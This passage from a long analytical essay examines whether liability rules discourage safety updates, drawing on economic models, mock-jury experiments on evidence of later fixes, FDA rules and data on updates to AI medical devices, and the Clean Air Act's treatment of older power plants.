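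Making vendors pay for losses performs worst overall. August's summary of the research, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that a vendor facing this liability tends to raise its price so that fewer people use the product, even when it also invests more in security. This liability helps mainly in the long run when zero-day attacks are rare, and even then a security standard can work better. If zero-day attacks are common and patches are fairly cheap to install, August and Tunca recommend making the vendor pay part of the installation cost.

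These findings don't show that liability for losses discourages patches. In the summary, that liability covers zero-day attacks, which happen before the vendor could have released a patch. The comparison therefore covers investment in security and the number of users, but not whether a vendor would withhold a patch it has ready. A vendor that must pay for installation could even have a reason to withhold a patch, since it would avoid that cost by never releasing one.

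Installation costs matter less for a hosted chatbot, because the developer can update every user at once. They matter more for business customers, who may have to test their own applications with each new model. *Security Patch Management*, a model of how often vendors release patches and customers install them, finds that sharing the cost can align the two schedules. In the model, liability alone can't produce the best outcome unless the schedules already match. By that reasoning, a developer that wants customers to stop using an old snapshot might do better to help pay for their testing.

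Lam (2015) proposes combining a minimum security standard with liability for only part of the damage. In Lam's model, the right combination leads companies to invest the ideal amount in security. For a chatbot, partial liability would reduce what a company saves by updating it, so the standard would have to cover known faults as well as the product's condition at release.

Economists wrote all of these models before chatbots were in wide use. Most of the models cover attacks by outsiders or physical products with a single hidden danger, whereas retraining a chatbot can remove one fault and introduce several others. The worked example accounts for this only through an expected cost of new faults, which a real developer may find very hard to estimate.

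### What the models leave out

The most obvious omission from the worked example is reputation. At a 1% chance of liability, updating costs the developer $5 million more than it saves in damages. The developer would lose the same amount in revenue if the fault made 25,000 subscribers paying $20 a month leave ten months early, and in that case it should repair the fault even if nobody sues. But customers leave only if they hear about the fault, and the news often doesn't cover injuries that never reach court.

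Some economists think that markets can give companies much of the incentive to make products safe that liability would. According to Hylton (2013), Polinsky and Shavell (2010) concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. Daughety and Reinganum explain part of the reasoning, which is that customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product, so the company already bears the cost of harm to them. This works badly for chatbots, because few users can judge how likely a chatbot is to give dangerous advice after several hours of conversation.

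Insurance could encourage or discourage updates. If an insurer pays most of the damages and charges the same premium whether or not the developer updates, the developer saves little by preventing injuries and still has to pay for testing. But the insurer also benefits from preventing injuries and could demand the update. If one insurer covers last year's injuries and another covers this year's, the first would prefer the developer to wait, while the second would want the update immediately. Daughety and Reinganum's survey doesn't cover insurance or companies that can't pay what they owe.

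A developer close to bankruptcy has little financial reason to update its models. Suppose it has $10 million and expects to owe $50 million for past injuries. If an update would save it $30 million in future liability, its owners wouldn't benefit, because they will lose everything anyway, but testing the update would use up money they still control. The developer also doesn't need to fear that an update will hurt its pending cases, so if it leaves a model unchanged, that is probably because liability no longer affects it.

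The models also assume that companies know the rules on evidence and act on them. In *Herndon v. Seven Bar Flying Service* (1983), a federal appeals court found no evidence that manufacturers knew about Rule 407. Carver responds by listing articles written for manufacturers and their lawyers, including a 1989 article in which a lawyer for Piper Aircraft discussed the financial incentive to delay fixes. These articles make it likely that large companies with experienced lawyers know about this incentive, but they don't show that Piper or any other company delayed a fix because of it.

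Carver and Ben-Shahar also assumed, without measuring it, that a fix greatly helps a plaintiff in court. If the fix in the worked example raised each plaintiff's chance of winning by one percentage point instead of ten, the 40 pending claims would add $400,000 to the cost of the update instead of $4 million, and the developer would need less than one month of remaining use to recover its costs.

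## Mock-jury experiments on evidence of later fixes

Carver and Ben-Shahar assumed that evidence of a fix greatly improves a plaintiff's chances in court. Chao, a law professor at the University of Denver, and his student Santos measured the effect on more than 1,700 mock jurors in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (2019). They recruited the jurors online for a few dollars each and showed each one a single version of a trial in a video lasting 15 to 17 minutes. A judge introduced the case, a lawyer for each side argued it over narrated slides, and the judge explained the law. The jurors then decided whether the defendant was liable. Those who found it liable also set the damages and considered whether the plaintiff was partly at fault.

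### A staircase and a snowboard

In the staircase case, a tenant fell down steep stairs in her apartment building and sued the landlord for negligence. Some jurors heard only the basic case, and some also heard the landlord argue that safer stairs were not feasible. Others heard that argument and then learned that the landlord had later added a landing.

In the snowboard case, an injured snowboarder sued the manufacturer over the board's design. The company argued that it had made the board as safe as it could while still letting customers choose their own bindings. Some jurors also learned that it had later made a safer board.

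Each case had two further versions, in which the judge told jurors how they could use the evidence of the fix. In the version with a simple instruction, the judge said they could use it for one purpose but not another. In the version with a detailed instruction, the judge also explained that the rule exists to encourage people to fix problems.

| Added to the trial | Effect on liability, staircase | Effect on liability, snowboard |
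|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the fix | Plaintiff won more often | Plaintiff won more often, but the increase was smaller |
| Simple instruction | Apparent decrease, not statistically significant | No visible effect |
| Detailed instruction | Decrease, but only part of the fix's effect disappeared | Apparent decrease, not statistically significant |

The evidence made plaintiffs more likely to win in both cases, and even the smaller increase was sizable and statistically significant. But in the snowboard case it also seemed to reduce the award. When jurors knew about the redesign, average damages fell from $310,000 to $259,000, and the share of fault assigned to the snowboarder rose from 31% to 46%. Neither change met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = .076 for damages and p = .11 for fault). The drop in net damages, the amount left after deducting for the snowboarder's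 own fault, was significant (p = .04). Chao and Santos found no such effect in the staircase case.

How far net damages fell depends on what the fault figure means. Chao calls it a rate in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*, which could mean the average share of blame given to the snowboarder or the share of jurors who blamed him at all. If it is the average share, net damages fell by about 35%, from roughly $214,000 to $140,000. If it is the share of jurors, net damages fell by between 16% and 35%, provided the jurors who blamed him gave him the same share of the blame in both versions.

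The result for net damages is also weaker than its p-value suggests, because Chao and Santos looked at several outcomes in two cases. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a statistically significant result by chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level is about 40%.

A company deciding whether to release a fix would care most about the expected cost of a case, which is the chance of losing multiplied by the average award. Chao, Robertson and Yokum, in *The Case for Scientific Jury Experiments*, give a hypothetical case in which 324 of 800 jurors find the defendant liable and award an average of $1.42 million, making the expected cost about $575,000. In the snowboard experiment, the expected cost did not differ significantly between any versions, because the plaintiff won more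 often but received less.

The fix may still have cost the manufacturer money. Jurors' awards vary so widely that the 95% confidence interval for the average award in the hypothetical case runs from $450,000 to $3.7 million. An experiment this imprecise could easily miss a difference that would matter to a company facing dozens of lawsuits.

### Why the awards may have fallen

Chao and Santos suggest that the redesign made the manufacturer seem less blameworthy. Other studies have found that jurors award more when they think worse of the defendant's conduct. The law firm Holland & Hart, in *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*, quotes Chao and Santos's suspicion that damages fall only when a fix makes the defendant "look like a good citizen". Adding a landing to a staircase may not have impressed jurors in the same way.

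The lower average could also arise because only jurors who found the manufacturer liable set damages, and the evidence of the redesign changed who those jurors were. In an invented example, 40 of 100 jurors find the company liable without the evidence and award an average of $310,000. With the evidence, the same 40 jurors award the same amounts, but ten more jurors hesitantly find the company liable and award an average of $55,000. The average award falls to $259,000, although no juror awards less than before. The expected cost of the case rises slightly, from $124,000 to $129,500.

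If Chao and Santos are right, a defendant can sometimes gain by telling the jury about its own fix. Chao advises defendants to consider this when they are likely to lose on liability and the main dispute is over damages. By that reasoning, a fix would do a company the least harm in court when the old version was plainly dangerous, which is also when users most need the fix. But if hesitant jurors brought down the average award, the company gains nothing by mentioning the fix. Chao and Santos acknowledge that the cause of the lower awards is unclear. Chao, Robertson and Yokum later listed lower damages as a general finding, without mentioning that the staircase case did not show it. The three run Hugo Analytics, which sells such experiments to trial lawyers.

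Even a modest fall in awards would change the calculations in the previous section, where a fix added $4 million to the expected damages on 40 pending claims. That increase could come from raising each plaintiff's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. In that case, the fix would add only $800,000 if awards also fell by 16%, and nothing if they fell by 20%.

### Whether jurors can set a fix aside

A judge who admits evidence of a fix for a limited purpose relies on jurors to ignore it for every other purpose. Chao and Santos found little sign that a bare instruction gets jurors to do this. A detailed instruction did better in both cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

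In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski review several psychological explanations for why such instructions fail. Jurors may see no reason to ignore something relevant, especially if nobody explains why they should. Trying not to think about something can also bring it to mind. In one experiment, students told not to think of a white bear reported thinking of one more than once a minute. Finally, information can change how people interpret what they hear afterwards. A juror who knows that the manufacturer redesigned the board may listen more sceptically to its engineers without noticing. Giving a reason mainly addresses the first problem, jurors' willingness to ignore the evidence, which may be why the detailed instruction removed only part of the effect.

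Judges also have trouble disregarding biasing information. Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information*, gave judges and potential jurors a written product liability case. Some participants received no biasing information, while others received information that counted against the defendant and were told either to use it or to disregard it. According to Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002), in *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases*, judges and jurors found the defendant liable more often after seeing the information, even when told to disregard it. Bornstein and colleagues don't specify whether the information concerned a later fix. Chao and Santos mention one older study of Rule 407 itself, and criticise the earlier research for typically relying on short written cases and small samples.

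The experiments suggest that a California judge's instruction to consider a fix only for the strict liability claim protects a company much less than excluding the evidence altogether. For a popular chatbot, even excluding the evidence may not keep it from every juror, since some will have used the product and noticed the change, or read about it. Bornstein and colleagues tested the effect of damaging outside information by giving 72 students a case against a chemical company, preceded by a news article. Of those who read a neutral article, 46% found the company liable, compared with 75% of those who read about earlier lawsuits and an alleged cover-up. News of a safety update is much milder and might even favour the company.

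The timing of an instruction may matter too. In a second experiment by Bornstein and colleagues, a warning to ignore the publicity made jurors see the defendant as less culpable only if they heard it both before and after the evidence. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) found that warning jurors about hindsight before they heard a case lowered their estimates of how likely the injury had been. A judge could give a similar warning before jurors hear about a fix, but neither experiment tested that.

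Some evidence also suggests that real juries handle the law better than these findings imply. Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012), in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, studied the deliberations of fifty civil juries and rejected the common belief that jurors either ignore their instructions or are hopelessly confused by them.

### Hindsight, or a reasonable inference?

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) illustrates this hindsight bias with the example of a city that hires no bridge tenders for the winter and then loses a bridge to ice and drifting boats. The chance of such a disaster might have been only 4% when the city made its decision, but jurors who know it happened may feel that it was inevitable.

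Every juror in Chao and Santos's experiments knew about the injury, so hindsight about the accident was present in all the versions. Chao and Santos measured the additional effect of knowing about the fix. Hindsight could also contribute to that effect, because a solution often looks obvious once someone has found it. A jury might see a simple rule that ends a chatbot's role-play when a user mentions suicide, and forget that the developer had to find it among dozens of ideas that didn't work.

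But jurors who give weight to a fix may be rational. A manufacturer knows more than a juror about the dangers of its product and the cost of changing it, so its decision to change the product is evidence about both. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, makes a related point about hindsight experiments that compare different people. Those who know the outcome have more information than those who don't, and a rational person would use it. The higher liability rates therefore don't show that the jurors reached wrong verdicts. This hardly matters for a company's incentives, since the company pays the same damages whether or not the jury was biased.

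It is also hard to tell why the fix had a bigger effect on liability in the staircase case, because the two cases differed in the kind of defendant, the product, the plaintiff's activity and the legal claim. The claim alone could make a difference. When Cupp and Polage (2002) gave mock jurors the same test of liability worded as either negligence or strict liability, those who heard the negligence version found the defendant liable more often. A chatbot case could resemble either experiment, or neither. The study by Chao and Santos appears to have no published replication, and none of their jurors considered software.

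### From a juror's verdict to a company's decision

Chao and Santos counted individual verdicts, but real jurors must reach a verdict together, so evidence of a fix can affect the outcome more than the individual figures suggest. Suppose such evidence raises each juror's chance of initially favouring the plaintiff from 40% to 50%, and the plaintiff wins whenever at least seven of twelve independent jurors start on that side. The plaintiff's chance of winning then rises from about 16% to 39%. Real juries don't follow such a simple rule, and discussion can change minds in either direction. Chao, Robertson and Yokum warn that a group occasionally ends up with a more extreme view than any of its members had at the start.

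Jurors at a real trial also hear more of the facts and know that the outcome matters, which could make them more careful. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a review of research methods, notes that leaving out cross-examination can make mock trials less realistic. In a lawsuit over a chatbot, an engineer could explain under questioning why an update took six months, but a 15-minute video leaves little time for such testimony.

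The experiments also compared a jury that heard about a fix with a jury that heard nothing about what the company did next. But if a company leaves a dangerous chatbot unchanged, the plaintiff's lawyers may try to tell the jury that it is still supplying the faulty version. According to Holland & Hart, a repair suggests that the company could have acted earlier, but doing nothing suggests that it doesn't care about safety. A version of the snowboard trial in which the manufacturer knowingly kept selling the old board would have better tested the incentive to leave a product unchanged. Jurors might have punished that manufacturer more than the one that redesigned its board.

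None of these researchers observed a company deciding whether to make a fix. Harvard Wiki's *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a teaching text on evidence law, says neither side of the debate has data on whether excluding evidence of later fixes changes what mass producers do. A companion text, *The Exploding Pinto*, says it is just as plausible that most individuals have never heard of the rule.

Large companies have lawyers who know the rule, but those lawyers act on what they expect juries to do. Holland & Hart tells readers that the study confirms some of the most common fears about later fixes, then explains that a fix may also reduce damages. A cautious lawyer who remembers only the fears could advise a company to delay an update that would have cost it little or nothing at trial.

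## How often medical AI devices are updated

Medical devices are among the few AI products with public records of their updates. In the United States, the FDA regulates much of the software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease, and it publishes summaries of the devices it allows onto the market. Researchers who used these summaries to count updates found few. But manufacturers often need the FDA's permission to change a medical device, so the low counts may reflect the burden of re-approval more than any fear of lawsuits.

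The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorized AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. None appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

### When a changed device needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process instead. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

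The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and before any major change to its intended use. For smaller changes, it only has to keep a record. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, whose manufacturers generally need to file a supplement (a further application to the FDA) for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

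A change that improves a device can also "affect" its safety. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives manufacturers a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new 510(k). According to the National Law Review (2017), a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity needs only a written justification, while a change that introduces a new risk of significant harm needs a new 510(k) unless the existing device already controls that risk. A manufacturer can also repair software without a submission if the repair only returns the device to the specifications the FDA cleared.

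Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. It can fix a bug that makes the program crash, or close a security hole, without asking the FDA. It will probably need a new submission to retrain the model to miss fewer strokes in patients over 80, even though this is the only one of the three changes that makes the software better at finding strokes.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

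Since December 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to get some later changes authorized in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device, much as providers can describe planned changes under the EU's AI Act. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts:

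1. The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It also explains how often changes will happen, whether software or staff will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, release it and inform users.
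3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it finds problems that the manufacturer can't resolve, it may authorize the device without the plan.

When the manufacturer wants to make a change, it checks whether the change is on the list and, if so, follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it without a further submission. If the new version fails, or the change isn't on the list, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, and a significant change will probably need a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order. Amending the plan also generally requires a new submission.

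A PCCP has to be specific. The FDA recommends that it include a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. This makes a PCCP, like a plan under the AI Act, less useful for fixing unexpected faults.

A plan also doesn't require the manufacturer to update anything. The FDA doesn't treat skipping a planned change as a departure from the plan.

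### Fibresolve, a lung-scan device updated under a plan

Fibresolve is software from Imvaria that looks for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, on CT scans. Doctors find the disease hard to distinguish from other lung diseases, and some patients need a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024 through the De Novo process. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* concluded that the device offered "a small probable benefit". Patients could get the wrong treatment after a false alarm, or the right treatment late if the software misses the disease.

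According to the FDA's database, Imvaria applied on 30 June 2025 to add a PCCP and received clearance on 7 November, 130 days later. The clearance (FDA, 2025) covers three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. Each new version has to perform at least about as well as the previous one, and Imvaria has to test it by the same statistical standards as the original device.

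The company's researchers describe the resulting update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out. If any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1.

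They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| False alarms among the other patients | 29 of 217 (13.4%) | 26 of 217 (12.0%) |

The improvement is small and not statistically significant, but the plan didn't require one. It only required showing, with reasonable confidence, that neither measure had fallen by ten percentage points or more. Version 2 would still have met that requirement if it had found three fewer patients than version 1 instead of three more, with the same statistical uncertainty, though it might have failed another of the plan's tests.

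Another weakness is that the patients' scans date from 2005 to 2018. The FDA had already warned that results from these scans might not hold for modern equipment, and it required Imvaria to study the first version on newer ones. Imvaria tested version 2 on the old scans again, which allows a fair comparison between the versions but leaves the same doubt about how well either performs today.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan made the route to patients much faster and that it came with the original authorization. According to the FDA's records, Imvaria added it later. The company therefore waited more than four months for a regulator to review the plan, rather than version 2. If a submission for version 2 alone would have taken as long, the plan saves time only from the second update onwards.

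The plan would help with an unexpected fault only if it permits the repair. If hospitals found that Fibresolve misread images from a new type of scanner, Imvaria could retrain it on such images under the plan. If the best repair were a new warning that a scan suggests some other lung disease, Imvaria would probably need another submission, because none of the three permitted changes would let the software report a different diagnosis.

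### Six retrained devices out of 416

The main source on updates before PCCPs is a count by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Regulating AI Adaptation*. They started with the FDA's list of 521 authorizations of AI devices up to October 2022 and added 46 later ones that built on them. Many of the 567 were for new versions of existing products. Wu and colleagues treated an authorization as an update if the manufacturer had compared the device with an earlier AI device of its own in the same product category. Grouping each device with its updates left 416 separate devices.

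Manufacturers had updated 101 of the 416 at least once, typically about 17 months after the previous authorization. They reported retraining only six on new data. Many of the 101 appear in more than one row of this table:

| Reported change | Devices |
|---|---|
| A new task, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists | 55 |
| Software or hardware changes unrelated to the model | 37 |
| Changes to the model that the manufacturer did not specify | 22 |
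| A new type of input, such as 3D mammograms | 21 |
| A new model design | 13 |
| Retraining on new data | 6 |
| A new patient group, such as children | 5 |

Newer devices had less time to receive an update, so Wu and colleagues also estimated the chance that a device would be updated by a given age. It was about 20% within two years and about 35% within seven. The estimated chance of retraining was only 1.4% within two years and never rose above 1.7%.

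The true rate of retraining was probably higher, because the public summaries often describe changes in vague phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements". If the manufacturers had retrained all 22 devices whose changes were unspecified, the total would be 28 of 416, or about 7%.

The method also misses changes that needed no submission. A manufacturer could have fixed crashes, closed security holes and made small adjustments every month without adding to the count. The method will miss more changes as PCCPs spread. For example, version 2 of Fibresolve needed no submission of its own, so a repeat of the count would miss it.

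Adding features and retraining a model can both require a submission to the FDA. Manufacturers went back to the FDA at least 55 times to add tasks, so the cost of re-approval did not stop them when they expected to sell more. Wu and colleagues infer that companies have a much stronger economic incentive to add features than to improve the original model.

Fear of liability could also contribute to this pattern. Retraining a model to miss fewer wrist fractures might help a patient sue over a fracture the old model missed. Adding a feature for ankles carries less of this risk because it doesn't suggest that the old software was bad at wrists. The data are consistent with either explanation, and Wu and colleagues did not ask manufacturers about their reasons.

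### Retraining can make a device worse elsewhere

How much a low rate of retraining matters depends on how much retraining helps patients. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on models they built to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained three models, each on images from a different American hospital: Stanford in California, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland. They then tested each model at each of the other two hospitals, retrained it on 5,000 images from that hospital, and tested it again both there and at the original hospital.

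They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a collapsed lung than to one without. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The NIH model scored 0.645 in Boston. Retraining it on Boston images raised that score to 0.883 but lowered its score at its original hospital from 0.835 to 0.691. Across all six pairs of hospitals, retraining on average raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by 0.176. If a manufacturer sent such an update to every customer, patients at the original hospital would be worse off.

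Retraining may not always involve this trade-off. Wu and colleagues used only images from the new hospital, and they acknowledge that other methods, such as mixing in different data, could change the outcome. A manufacturer could also give each hospital its own version. Wu and colleagues wrote that the FDA's 510(k) rules didn't allow this, but the agency's later guidance lets a PCCP include changes adapted to a particular hospital.

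The experiment shows why counting retrained devices is a poor way to measure missing safety updates. Some devices that have not been retrained may be dangerously out of date, but others may be better left unchanged until the manufacturer has tested a new version at every kind of hospital that uses the device.

Manufacturers may not know which of their devices have become less accurate. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. Patients are unlikely to sue over a decline that nobody has noticed, so liability gives the manufacturer little reason to correct it.

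### Few devices have a plan

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) should make updates cheaper, but few manufacturers have used them so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues attribute this to "unidentified barriers". They found that the process was generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, so inexperience with the FDA is not an obvious explanation.

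Timing probably explains part of why so few of the 794 devices have a predetermined change control plan. The FDA did not finalize its guidance on these plans until December 2024, when it had already authorized many of the devices. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 15 AI devices with a plan at the end of 2024. If the two counts are comparable, manufacturers obtained 28 plans in 2025, nearly twice as many as in all earlier years combined.

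A newer review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, also found that PCCPs are becoming more common. By April 2026, 34 radiology AI devices had a PCCP, 22 of which were cleared in 2025. Among all medical devices, with or without AI, the review found 170 with a PCCP, compared with the 53 that Carvalho and colleagues had found at the end of 2024. Use may grow further, because the FDA recently refused to exempt a group of radiology products from 510(k) review and reaffirmed PCCPs as its preferred way of handling changes.

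Another likely reason is that the plans are limited. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 article on European plans to introduce PCCPs for medical devices, objects that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, which is often impossible for innovative products. Wu and colleagues add that manufacturers still have to carry out and document rigorous tests under a plan, which accounts for much of the time and cost. A company with few customers may not be able to afford regular updates, in which case it has no use for a plan.

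Liability could in theory discourage plans too. A plan lists possible improvements, and the FDA recommends publishing a summary of them. A patient's lawyer might present that list as evidence that the manufacturer knew how to make the device safer. This is speculation, and the growth in 2025 suggests that any such fear hasn't stopped manufacturers from applying now that the FDA has explained what it expects.

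Dabek and colleagues counted plans, not updates. A plan only permits a manufacturer to make updates, and the manufacturer may never use it. The radiology review found that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device or a fall in accuracy that would trigger retraining.

### The belief that the FDA must approve security patches

Manufacturers sometimes don't update a device because they or their customers misunderstand the rules. For years, many people in health care believed that a manufacturer needed FDA approval to install a security patch.

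The best-documented case dates from 2009, when a computer worm called Conficker infected 344 computers, all from one manufacturer, that hospitals used to view medical images. According to AuntMinnie's *Conficker worm highlights PACS cybersecurity issues*, the manufacturer told security expert Rodney Joffe that the FDA required 90 days' notice before anyone could patch the machines. Joffe told Congress about the problem, and CBS News reported the 90-day wait as a legal requirement. But a security director at Philips, a rival manufacturer, told AuntMinnie that the claim about the rule was "misinformation".

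The FDA published a notice saying that it was aware of "misinterpretation" of its rules and typically didn't need to review software changes made for cybersecurity. In a talk, the security researcher Fu (2012) called the claim that FDA rules prevent software updates false, but said he could understand where it came from. An FDA official was still correcting the claim at a conference in 2017, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS 2017* (2017). An FDA fact sheet lists the claim among common myths about medical devices and states that manufacturers "can always update a medical device for cybersecurity".

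The official position has exceptions, which may have helped the belief persist. The FDA says it "typically" doesn't review such changes. Fierce Healthcare notes that the agency doesn't regard a patch as routine if it fixes a vulnerability that could cause serious harm or death. A cautious manufacturer might therefore hesitate to release patches for the most dangerous vulnerabilities.

The repeated corrections show that the belief lasted for years, but none of these sources measured how many patches it delayed or for how long. Even the Conficker case is ambiguous, because the manufacturer may have sincerely believed in the 90-day rule or used it as an excuse. Joffe did not name the manufacturer, so nobody could check its account. None of the hospitals his group contacted had heard from the manufacturer about the infection, although no FDA rule prevented it from telling them.

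Manufacturers also had good reasons to patch slowly. The Philips director explained that a faulty patch could disable a machine during a heart procedure, so the company had to test each patch first. Some devices stayed in use for 10 to 12 years, and current patches no longer worked on them.

Mistaken beliefs about liability, such as the idea that any update brings an old product under the new EU directive, could have a similar effect. The FDA could correct the belief about patches because it enforces the rule, but no single authority can give AI developers the same assurance about what juries in 50 states will do.

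### When FDA approval blocks lawsuits

Makers of some medical devices also have a protection from liability that chatbot makers lack. The Medical Device Amendments, a federal law from 1976, prevent states from setting device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. A state court's verdict that a design is defective can amount to such a requirement, so federal approval of the design can block, or "preempt", the lawsuit. The extent of this protection depends on how the device reached the market.

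In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr proceed with her claims against Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her claims could proceed because the FDA, which had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) process, had found only that it was equivalent to older devices and had not required any particular design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

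In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's artery. The device had premarket approval, so Medtronic needed the FDA's permission for any design change that affected safety. The Supreme Court held that the approval blocked Riegel's claims of negligence and strict liability. Patients can still sue over such a device if the manufacturer violated the federal requirements and state law allows a claim for that violation.

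| Route to market | What a later change needs | Protection from claims over the design |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), used by most AI devices | A new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Little, under *Lohr* |
| De Novo, used by the first version of Fibresolve | The same as for a 510(k) device | The Supreme Court has not decided |
| Premarket approval | A supplement for most changes that affect safety or effectiveness | Broad, under *Riegel* |

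For a device with premarket approval, *Riegel* removes much of liability's influence on updates. The manufacturer saves little in damages by making the design safer, but it also faces little risk of liability for an update that the FDA has approved. It has a strong reason to wait for that approval, because releasing a change without a required supplement breaks federal rules and may allow patients to sue.

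Manufacturers of most AI devices need the FDA's permission for significant changes, but clearance generally doesn't protect them from lawsuits over either the old version or the new one. A predetermined change control plan reduces the need for permission but not the exposure to lawsuits. If an update made under a plan injures someone, the manufacturer of a 510(k) device can't rely on *Riegel*.

### Separating re-approval from liability

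The same manufacturers face both regulatory review and liability, so a low count of updates isn't evidence of which one is responsible. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company could retrain its stroke software to miss fewer strokes. The update would save it $300,000 in future damages and bring in $150,000 from customers. Building and testing the update would cost $400,000, a new regulatory submission $250,000, and damages for injuries from new faults $20,000. The company would gain $450,000 and spend $670,000, so it doesn't release the update.

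With a PCCP already in place, the company wouldn't need the submission, so its costs would fall to $420,000 and it would release the update. But if the update also added $100,000 to the damages in pending cases, the costs would be $520,000 and the company would hold it back despite the plan. It would then release the update only if the courts also excluded the update as evidence. Abolishing liability would not help, because the company would no longer save the $300,000 in damages, and the $150,000 from customers would not cover the $400,000 for building and testing.

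FDA records would show the same unchanged device whether the company was avoiding the submission, the pending lawsuits or the cost of testing.

Comparing the routes to market doesn't solve the problem either. Carvalho and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices with premarket approval. That is about 32 per device, although the article gives the figure as 3177, apparently missing the decimal point. These devices have the strongest protection from lawsuits, but that may not be why they have so many supplements. They also need supplements for smaller changes, so more of their updates appear in the records. Many have been on the market for decades, while most AI devices are only a few years old.

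Researchers' explanations concern re-approval and cost. The article on European reform attributes the use of unchanging models in Europe to the paperwork and expense of a new assessment. Wu and colleagues list the costs of data, computing and regulation, along with weak demand, and do not mention lawsuits. Liability could still be a cause, since Wu and colleagues weren't looking for it and companies rarely disclose such motives.

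A change in liability law would be a better test of whether liability discourages updates, if the re-approval rules stayed the same. *Riegel* was such a change for devices with premarket approval, and research on implants comes closer to such a test than any count of AI updates does.

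## Evidence from power plants, implants, drugs, cars and security software

The effects of re-approval and liability are easier to tell apart in some older industries than in medical AI, because one pressure changed while the other stayed much the same. American power plants show the effect of penalizing changes without adding liability, because owners who modified an old plant risked stricter pollution rules, not injury claims.

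### Power plants that could lose an exemption

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to pollution standards for new power plants but exempted existing ones. Lawmakers expected new plants to replace the old ones over time. In 1977, Congress tightened the rules so that new coal plants effectively needed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust and can cost 30% as much as the plant. Congress also created New Source Review, which ended an old plant's exemption if its owner made a "major modification". The exemption works much like the grandfather clause for older high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act.

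Routine maintenance did not count as a major modification, but owners and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) never agreed on what was routine. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes a dispute over a Detroit Edison plant. In 2000, the company wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have saved fuel and made the plant more reliable. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. The company eventually agreed to run the plant no harder than before, which avoided the new standards but gave up part of the benefit.

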